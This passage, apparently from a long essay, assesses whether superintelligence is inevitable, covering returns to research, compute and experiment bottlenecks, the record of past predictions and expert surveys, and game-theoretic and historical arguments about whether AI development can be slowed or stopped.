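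Others get very different numbers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fivefold speed-up would be enough to double progress, and cites another group's model that puts the figure at about eight. Anthropic had said that doubling progress would take about ten times the boost it was then observing, which implies a figure near 40. The range of expert estimates, from 5 to 40, suggests that nobody knows very precisely how labour turns into progress.

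Cotra writes in a subtitle that superintelligence could arrive within a year on a "naive extrapolation", if acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds depends on how quickly research gets harder.

### Returns to research

Economists and AI forecasters represent this with a number, *r*, the returns to research. *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Twice the efficiency means the same computing power does twice as much work.

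Suppose AI does all the research, the amount of hardware is fixed, and research effort per month is proportional to software efficiency. This last assumption is reasonable in a simple model, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. To double efficiency, the researchers must multiply their cumulative effort by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before it. But twice as many researchers are now doing that work, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

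2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−*r*)/*r*).

When *r* is 1.2, the next doubling takes 1.78 times as much work, but the workforce has also doubled, so it takes 0.89 times as long. When *r* is 0.7, the next doubling takes 2.69 times as much work and 1.35 times as long. The dividing line is *r* = 1, where every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times as efficient, and the table shows how long they would take if the first took six months.

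| Returns to research, *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.7 years |

If *r* stayed at 1.2, efficiency would become infinite after about four and a half years. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. They expect friction to bend the curve into an S long before that point. An *r* below 1 rules out an explosion in this model, but it doesn't keep AI at the human level. Software would still become a thousand times more efficient within 27 years, even if nobody bought another chip.

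Estimates of *r* depend heavily on how one measures research effort, and the same record of progress can put *r* on either side of the dividing line. Genewein and colleagues report that training efficiency has roughly tripled each year. If cumulative effort doubled each year, *r* would be log 3 ÷ log 2, or about 1.6. If computing power is a better measure of effort, and the computing power for experiments has grown as fast as that for the largest training runs, about fourfold a year, *r* would be log 3 ÷ log 4, or about 0.8.

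Published estimates of *r* also fall on both sides of 1. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, put it a little below 1 for a leading chess program. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that it could well exceed 1 for AI software in general. No single figure is reliable, and *r* may change as the easy improvements run out.

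### Bottlenecks

The best-known evidence that research gets harder is the eighteenfold fall in research productivity on computer chips, which Thorstad cites against an intelligence explosion. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) documented it in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*

But the chip figures imply a high *r*. Density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. If cumulative effort grew about as fast as yearly effort, *r* was roughly 5. Each doubling in density then took about 15% more work than the last, so if the workforce had doubled with every generation of chips, each doubling would have taken less time. "Ideas are getting harder to find" is therefore compatible with accelerating progress, as long as they get harder slowly enough. Chips may be an unusually favourable case, though, and *r* could be lower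 for AI software.

Experiments are a more serious obstacle. In the simple model, a larger AI workforce does proportionally more research, but researchers have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. In Cotra's model, where labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the workforce on fixed hardware multiplies research output by only √2, a 41% increase. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling of efficiency would then take 1.26 times as long as the last (1.78 ÷ 1.41). Progress would accelerate only if *r* were above 2.

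One good reply is that more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. If that need fell as fast for experiments as for everything else, the ratio would go back to 0.89. The real ratio is probably between the two figures, because some ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, and researchers can test those only at full scale. Another good reply is that the stock of chips is growing, which helps for as long as investors keep paying for it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown by about 1.5 times a year and investment in hardware by about 2.5 times.

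A third kind of bottleneck is work that AI cannot do. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main limit on progress. As an extreme case, suppose that coding takes half of a researcher's time and that every piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work. Then even instant coding could only double the researcher's output. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that if the amount of code more than doubles, the other work can't be such a strict bottleneck. That seems right unless much of the extra code has little value, which is quite possible when code takes almost no effort to produce.

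*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is useful evidence from people who saw the internal data, but the analysis behind it is redacted, and the finding covers only one year.

### Four routes to superintelligence

Even if AI research slows down, AI may still pass the human level in other ways. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes, which can operate at the same time: scaling up current systems, discovering a new paradigm, combining large numbers of AI agents into collectives more capable than any member, and having AI systems improve AI.

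One estimate of scaling multiplies the yearly growth factors for computing per dollar (1.5), investment (2.5) and algorithmic efficiency (3) to get about 11, rounded down to 10. If those trends lasted another ten years, "effective compute" would grow ten-billionfold. For every copy of an AI system that developers can run today, they could then run more copies than there are people.

A version of this argument holds even if investment stops growing and AI gets no more capable. On cautious assumptions, the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls to a quarter of its previous level each year. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $240,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A student could eventually afford something like the Navier–Stokes run, with its 10,000 agents. That run is also an early example of the route to superintelligence through collectives. However, proving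 theorems suits large groups of agents unusually well, because they can discard an attempt as soon as the proof checker rejects it.

Besides a shortage of training data, progress could be slowed by more advanced AI needing so much computing power that it cancels out the gains in efficiency. The relation between computing power and ability is harder to assess. If each further step in ability takes ten times the effective compute, tenfold growth a year yields one step a year, which is steady progress rather than an explosion. If ability is proportional to effective compute, the same growth makes ability increase exponentially. Genewein and colleagues think that either is possible, as is anything in between. They also say that nobody knows when such obstacles will start to slow automated AI research, because that automation has only just begun.

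### How far along the path

Developers now have a plausible path to superintelligence and have already gone some way along it. Their method has produced AI systems that surpass the best people in parts of mathematics and match them in forecasting, and these systems do a growing share of the work of improving the method. It is now hard to maintain, as Larson could in 2021, that nobody knows a path to human-level AI.

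On the public evidence, AI companies are not close to automating all of their research. The feedback loop in the returns-to-research model is complete only when AI does all the research. At Anthropic, Claude led about a quarter of it in August, with people supervising, and at OpenAI people still choose which ideas to pursue. AI's share could grow quickly. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But the last part of the work may be the hardest to automate, because it includes the judgement that models lack and that reinforcement learning is worst at teaching.

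One doubling of pace, at one company and mostly on tasks with clear answers, is also too little evidence to show whether acceleration compounds. We would expect a doubling at the start of either an intelligence explosion or a boost that fades as experiments become scarce. A second doubling within a year or so, without faster growth in computing power, would be strong evidence of compounding. If AI came to lead most of the research and the pace barely changed, that would suggest that bottlenecks do limit progress.

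Until then, it is reasonable to give superintelligence within a decade a substantial probability, but not to call it certain. The loop also depends on people for chips, electricity and permission. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after a security incident, even though its agents could have continued.

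## Past predictions and surveys of experts

People have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive for more than sixty years, and several of the predicted dates have passed without it. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a person can do, but by 1985 they were not. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. If a generation is thirty years, that deadline passed in 1997. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

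Vernor Vinge came closer when he wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, when language models were impressive but well short of superhuman at most things. His 2030 date has not yet passed, and neither have Ray Kurzweil's two best-known dates, 2029 for human-level AI and the mid-2040s for the Singularity, which Fisher and Severini say he pictures as a fusion of human and artificial intelligence.

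Many computer scientists were more cautious than Simon and Minsky. Famous quotations are a biased sample of what experts believed, because people rarely quote cautious forecasts that turned out to be reasonable. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists by the AI researcher Donald Michie. Only 1% expected computers with adult human intelligence in ten years and 17% in twenty, while 19% chose fifty years and 25% more than fifty. The paper also includes votes from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth, where 123 people said when they expected machines to be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

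### Events that came sooner than expected

Sceptics have made mistakes too. In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that no chess program could play a decent amateur game, and two years later the program Mac Hack beat him. Dreyfus replied, fairly, that he had only been describing the programs of 1965. But he had also argued that good players notice at a glance which few moves deserve thought, and that a machine that had to search through the possibilities would be overwhelmed by their number. The claim about machines proved wrong in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching some 200 million positions a second.

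Douglas Hofstadter made a different mistake in 1979, when he overestimated how much intelligence chess requires. He guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. But Deep Blue could only play chess. The Winograd Schema Challenge was later based on a similar overestimate of how much common sense its sentences required.

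Professional forecasters have also recently underestimated the speed of AI progress. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-month tournament in 2022 with 169 forecasters. About half were experts, and the rest were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%.

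AI also solved harder mathematics problems sooner than experts had forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked AI researchers in October 2023 when AI would be able to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 27 years. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came just under three years after the survey. In November 2025, ten months before the proof, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040.

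The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey on the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours.

None of these results refutes the forecasts, since a forecaster who gives an event even odds by 2050 also allows that it may happen much earlier. But an unbiased group of forecasters should predict dates that are too late about as often as dates that are too early, and all of these were too late. They were also all for tasks in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The researchers surveyed in 2023 thought it would take 17 years before AI could wire a new house, and that may turn out to be about right.

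### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus thought AI researchers kept making the same mistake, which he called the first-step fallacy. They would get a machine to do something impressive in a simple setting, then assume they had taken the first step on a continuous path to human-level AI. The progress was real, but the same methods might not get them all the way. His brother Stuart compared their reasoning to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

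In the 1960s, programs proved simple theorems and solved puzzles, and around 1970 one program could converse about coloured blocks on a tabletop. Researchers expected to extend these successes to the rest of the world, but that required common sense, which they could not write down. Larson makes a version of this argument when he complains that researchers were "picking the low-hanging fruit".

The record since 2020 fits much less well with the view that AI progress stalls when tasks become less tidy. Critics named particular obstacles for language models in advance, such as the language questions in Larson's book, and developers got past many of them within a few years.

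The fallacy was a warning that early success doesn't guarantee later success, not a proof that AI would fail. Stuart Dreyfus's comparison is convincing because we know how far away the Moon is and roughly how tall trees grow, but nobody knows how far machine learning is from human-level AI or how far it can go. The warning still applies to anyone who infers from AI's success at proving theorems that it will soon be as good at choosing which research to pursue or running a school.

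### What failed predictions show

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years from when they were writing. Experts' dates were much like non-experts' dates, and recent predictions were much like the ones that had already failed. Müller and Bostrom, citing later work by Armstrong and Sotala, remark that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when one asks.

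Forecasters who track real progress should predict a shorter wait as human-level AI gets closer. If people in 1970 and in 2010 both say "25 years", their answer probably reflects their psychology rather than progress in AI. Perhaps they choose 25 years because it is close enough to be exciting but far enough away that nobody will hold them to it.

The expected wait has shortened in more recent surveys. AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2023 survey, asked nearly the same question in three different years. In 2016, researchers gave an even chance that AI would be able to do every task within 45 years. In 2022 the figure was 37 years, and in 2023 it was 24. The wait shrank by 21 years in seven years, so the respondents were reacting to something besides the passage of time. But most of the change came in the year after ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that they had either missed a lot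 of earlier progress or overreacted to the news.

Past failed predictions don't show that the next one will fail. The predictions of Simon, Minsky and Good were wrong whether human-level AI arrives in 2035 or many decades later. Insiders can also be too pessimistic. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew two years later.

The record shows that an expert's predicted date is weak evidence by itself. Suppose 80% of experts would say "within 25 years" if that were true, and 70% would say it if it were false. Someone who thought it 50% likely should move only to about 53% after hearing one expert say it. The expert's reasons can be much stronger evidence than the date. Simon had a handful of small programs to go on, whereas a forecaster today can point to measured trends and to AI systems that already do research. That evidence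 should be judged on its merits, and Simon's mistake doesn't refute it.

Experts' predictions have been wrong by decades, some too early and others too late, so forecasts of human-level AI should cover a wide range of dates. Nobody in the field has yet shown enough precision to justify claiming to know that it will arrive by 2031, or that it won't arrive this century.

### Who answers the surveys

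A survey can include more than the few experts who like making predictions, but only if the others reply. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people in four groups, and 170 (31%) replied. The response rate was 65% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, 49% among those at a conference on the philosophy of AI, 29% among the hundred most-cited AI authors, and 10% among members of a Greek professional association.

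Conference-goers with a special interest in AGI supplied 72 of the survey's 170 replies, and the most-cited authors only 29. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that researchers who have chosen to work on general intelligence may be predisposed to expect it early. The AGI group's median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2040, compared with 2050 for the most-cited authors. The groups differed much more on superintelligence. The AGI group gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within thirty years of reaching human level, while the most-cited authors gave 50%.

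People who thought the question misguided may also have ignored the invitation, which said that the answers would be used in Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*. Dreyfus replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To check whether skeptics had been less likely to answer, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of the people who had not responded, and three then did. The two from the most-cited group expected human-level AI earlier than their group's median. This is mildly reassuring, but three people are too few to settle the matter.

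Grace and colleagues tried to avoid this bias. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, described the survey only vaguely and offered $50 for completing it. They got 2,778 replies, the most of any survey of AI researchers until then, but only 15% of the people they contacted responded. When they checked, they found no sign that replies from the other 85% would have changed the results much.

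These researchers know AI, but most have no particular skill at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore surveys a standing panel that includes superforecasters as well as AI scientists, economists and people from industry. In its survey of April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters both gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

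In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic compared its staff's expectations of AI with those of the American public. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half the staff expected AI to be capable of at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the survey company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults in August, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its employees. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do.

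The 39% is slightly too high as a measure of public opinion because it leaves out the adults who chose "don't know", who made up between 12% and 21% of the sample, depending on the question. Including them would lower the figure to between 31% and 34%. A repeat of the survey in September gave 44%, so opinion may also be changing.

The staff are in some ways the better-informed group, because they use the most advanced models every day, including some that the public has never seen. But people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and to keep expecting it while they work there, so the survey can't show how much the staff's answers reflect better information rather than selection. Even so, 9% of the staff who answered did not expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

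### How wording moves the date

The surveys define human-level AI differently, and the definition can affect the forecasts more than the choice of respondents does. The table includes AI Impacts' first survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

| Survey | Replies (response rate) | Milestone | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | Most professions, at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
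| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2016 | 352 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| | | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2138 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Every task, as in 2016 | 2047 |
| | | Every occupation, as in 2016 | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Standing panel | Better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

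The strangest result is the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the 2023 forecasts for the two were 69 years apart. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to reconcile the answers. Those asked about occupations had first thought about specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have reminded them how much a job involves. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap.

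Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for a year or a probability. In 2023, half the respondents estimated the year in which the chance of AI that could do every task would reach a given level, such as 50%. The other half estimated the chance of such AI by a given year. The first group put an even chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate. Grace and colleagues gave the two equal weight, so the headline date of 2047 partly results from that choice.

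Wording also affects how many people say "never". At the 2006 Dartmouth conference, 41% said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, but only 14% said people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. The word "every" may have led some people to say "never" because they could imagine a machine that thinks but not one that feels love, for example.

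The Forecasting Research Institute's panellists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. That agreement and the arrival of AGI could be years apart, because Chen and colleagues already think that AI has human-level intelligence and many other researchers don't. The institute's definition also requires the system to be on sale and to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, so a secret or very expensive AGI would not count.

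The wording of the panel's questions caused problems from the start. One question offered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticized it for offering no others. Someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario had to choose it anyway. The institute also revised its report after readers found an error involving a question about what panellists themselves would say, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

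On the path reading, present methods are enough, but none of these surveys asked about that directly. Müller and Bostrom came close by asking which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. Respondents could choose several, and 40% chose neural networks, while 33% chose methods that were then completely unknown. In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Roughly three-quarters of the several hundred people who answered, most of them academics, thought it unlikely or very unlikely.

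These answers show substantial expert opposition to the simplest form of the path reading, but they are weaker evidence about the path developers have actually taken, which combines scaling with new kinds of training. Someone could have answered "unlikely" in 2025 and still expected one or two new ideas to lead to AGI within ten years.

### Medians and "never"

A headline such as "experts expect human-level AI in 2050" gives only the median of a wide range of dates. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance of human-level AI, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance, so the typical respondent's range spanned about half a century. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

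The 2026 panel's median date of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The other 20% is the chance that AGI does not arrive this century, or that most of the panel refuses to call it AGI. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough chance of 40% (0.8 × 0.5) that AGI arrives by 2050. In the same way, the panel's quartiles of 2039 and 2065 become the dates by which AGI has a 20% and a 60% chance of arriving. The unconditional chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057.

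Few respondents rule out human-level AI when a survey offers "never" as an answer. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 4.1% said the chance would never reach 50%, and 16.5% said it would never reach 90%. The second figure matters more for inevitability, because those 28 people thought there would always be more than a 10% chance of failure. Müller and Bostrom left them out when calculating the median date of 2075 for a 90% chance. Counting "never" as later than any date would make the median later, moving it from halfway through the dated replies to 60% of the way through.

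Grace and colleagues instead replaced "never" with 100 million years. They then fitted each person's answers with a gamma distribution, a curve that always rises towards 100%. A researcher who gave dates for a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance therefore got a curve on which human-level AI is eventually certain, whatever that person thought about the remaining 10%. This is a convenient way to combine forecasts and has little effect on a median. But the method assumes eventual certainty, so the resulting chart is not evidence for it.

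Researchers are less confident about the step to superintelligence. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions two years after human-level AI, and a 60% chance after thirty years. In 2016 the answers were 10% and 50%. The expected date of human-level AI became fourteen years earlier between the two surveys, but opinion about what would follow hardly changed. The median respondent also thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was about as likely to be right as wrong.

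All these dates also leave out the possibility that people will decide to stop developing AI. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". AI Impacts used the same condition for its question about tasks, and also told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. A researcher who expected governments to ban human-level AI in 2030 and enforce the ban could therefore have answered "2047" without contradiction.

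## Whether development can be stopped or slowed

"Inevitable" can mean that no human choice could prevent human-level AI or superintelligence. That claim is a strong form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. A determinist about the steam engine would say that someone was going to build one at about that time no matter who was king, and that factories and industrial cities were bound to follow.

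### Determinism and its rivals

The main rival view is social constructivism, which holds that social groups decide what a technology becomes. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker supplied its standard example, the bicycle. In the 1870s and 1880s, athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and a little dangerous, while many women and older riders wanted one they were less likely to fall off. Pinch and Bijker argue that the low bicycle with equal wheels did not win on engineering alone, because these groups disagreed about what a good bicycle was. Other scholars put more weight on money and power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money", and argues that regulation can redirect a technology by changing what is profitable.

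These views conflict less than they seem to, because they often apply at different scales. A historian of one bicycle workshop sees many choices, while a historian comparing states over several centuries sees that those that neglected a useful weapon tended to adopt it later or lose to a neighbour that had it. Japan's rulers let gunmaking stagnate during more than two centuries of peace and near-isolation, then hurried to acquire modern weapons after American warships arrived in 1853. The pressure to improve came from foreign rivals, not from anything about guns themselves. The most defensible form of determinism therefore relies on competition, and it applies only where whoever holds back cannot control every rival.

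Belief in technological determinism can also help make it true. Dotson (2015) treats this belief as a barrier to democratic control of technology, because citizens who think a technology is unavoidable have little reason to argue about whether they want it.

### The competition argument

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gives the classic version of the argument that competition will prevent AI development from being stopped. Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a law against it just ensures that someone else gets it first.

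Vinge's argument has a gap. If every government feared superintelligence and enforced a ban, "someone else" would have to be a private group that could evade all of them. Such a group was easier to imagine in 1993, when nobody knew how much hardware a superhuman machine would need, than it is now, when the leading developers train their models in enormous data centres. The argument is much stronger if only some governments are afraid.

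The usual argument for inevitability is now "if we don't, someone else will", though some people give no reason at all. In Obsolete, Garrison Lovely quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told the New York Times in 2019 that "Technology happens because it is possible." A manifesto of effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement in favour of faster technological progress, says the engine of progress "cannot be stopped".

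### Two games with different answers

Game theory makes the competition argument precise. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. The payoffs below are invented. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, the competition argument holds, at least if the players meet only once and nobody can enforce an agreement.

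But the table leaves out any danger from racing. Suppose that if anyone races, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both players with −10 instead of their payoffs in the table. A's expected payoff from racing alone is now 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6, which is less than the 3 that A gets if both slow. The other payoffs change in the same way wherever someone races.

| | B slows | B races |
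|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | −1, 2.6 |
| **A races** | 2.6, −1 | −0.1, −0.1 |

This is a stag hunt, a game named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. A should slow if it expects B to slow, and race if it expects B to race. Mutual slowing and mutual racing are both stable, so the outcome depends on whether A and B trust each other to slow. With these numbers, A should slow if the chance that B will slow is above about 69%.

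The switch from one game to the other comes when the players believe the chance of catastrophe is above one in fourteen, or about 7%, whatever the true chance is. If A thinks the risk is 10% and B thinks it is 1%, B will still race. The outcome also depends on whether each racer adds to the risk. If each adds an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, two racers bring a 19% chance, and the payoff for racing against a racer is −1.09. This is slightly worse than the −1 for slowing alone, so each player should slow whatever the other does.

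Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the AI companies' situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma", because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but anyone who slows alone risks defeat. That description fits a stag hunt equally well. The two games differ in what a company would do if it were sure that its rivals had slowed. Many people at the companies say that they would slow too, which suggests a stag hunt. But such statements are weak evidence, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma also benefits from persuading the other to slow.

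Governments can also change the payoffs. In the original prisoner's dilemma, suppose a treaty imposes a penalty of 2.5 on anyone who races, and inspectors catch half of those who do. The average penalty for racing is then 1.25, which exceeds the advantage of 1, so both players should slow. The number of players is a harder problem. In the stag hunt, a company should slow if it has one rival that is 95% likely to slow. With ten such rivals acting independently, the chance that all of them slow is only 60%, and if a single racer is enough to spoil the agreement, the company should race.

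### Technologies that people have held back

History contains several exceptions to the idea that people build whatever they can, though none is a close match for AI.

Human reproductive cloning is one of the clearest examples of a technology whose development has been stopped or slowed. In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the only lamb born from 277 attempts to clone an adult sheep. Many countries banned the cloning of people within a few years, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly called for a worldwide prohibition, although its declaration wasn't binding. In 2018 scientists in China announced that they had cloned monkeys by the same basic method, which removed one reason to think cloning a person was impossible. Nearly three decades after Dolly, nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. The company Clonaid said in 2002 that it had, but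 it never produced any evidence.

However, the incentives to clone humans are much weaker than the incentives to build AI. A cloned baby would give a country no military advantage and a company little profit, and the early failures would be horrifying. A taboo may also fail to stop one determined person, as happened with gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The world could withstand that breach because two births do not automatically lead to millions, but a single breach might be enough to defeat a ban on superintelligence.

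Countries had much stronger incentives to build nuclear weapons. Sweden began research soon after the Second World War and planned reactors that could supply plutonium for a bomb. It gave up the option in the 1960s and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The cost, divisions in the governing party and the expectation of American help in a war all counted against a Swedish bomb. Switzerland's government declared in 1958 that its army should have nuclear weapons if necessary, and in 1962 Swiss voters rejected a ban on them. The country never got close to building one, signed the treaty in 1969 and dissolved its last planning committee in 1988. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

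These decisions show that a state can give up a weapon that its own generals want, even while rivals have it. But they limited the number of nuclear powers after the first bombs had been built, whereas preventing superintelligence means stopping the first one from being built. The history of the first atomic bomb supports Vinge's view. The United States began the Manhattan Project largely because it feared a German bomb, and continued after Germany had surrendered. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that the Germans had abandoned their effort, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

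The history of biological weapons shows that a country can sign a ban and secretly break it. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or stockpiling these weapons, took effect in 1975 but had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the real cause until 1992.

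The lesson for AI depends on how easily inspectors could detect cheating. Biologists can grow anthrax in a building that looks like a vaccine factory. A data centre that trains leading AI models can use as much electricity as a city, and it needs specialised chips that very few factories can make, so inspectors would have something to look for. Detection becomes harder as better software lets developers do the same work with fewer chips.

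The research group AI Impacts has looked for such cases more systematically. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects examples in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what people gave up:

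| Technology | Estimated value given up | Why people held back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
| Vaccine trials that infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the Covid-19 pandemic | Review boards get more blame for harm they allow than for harm from delay |

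The sums are large enough to show that people sometimes turn down valuable technologies. But the project found its cases by brainstorming, asking around and choosing promising ones, so it can't show how often restraint succeeds. The restraint was also often partial. France and China kept building nuclear power stations after Italy and Germany turned against them, and British researchers did infect volunteers with Covid-19 in 2021, after the first vaccines were in use.

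The project by definition covers harms that fall mainly on other people. A catastrophe from superintelligence would also kill or disempower the people who built it, which gives them a selfish reason for restraint that the builders of nuclear power stations mostly lacked. The payoff tables show that this reason helps only if they believe in the danger.

AI Impacts also lists chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, though it has not investigated them. Almost every country has phased them out, which makes this one of the best examples of worldwide restraint. It helped that manufacturers had working substitutes. The essay Keep the Future Human proposes a similar approach for AI, with hard global limits that would keep general capability at roughly the human level while leaving companies free to build powerful specialised tools. It is doubtful that such tools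 would be a good enough substitute, since much of the money in AI is invested in the hope of replacing general human labour. If the limits did work, they would prevent superintelligence but still largely allow human-level AI.

### How many companies would have to stop

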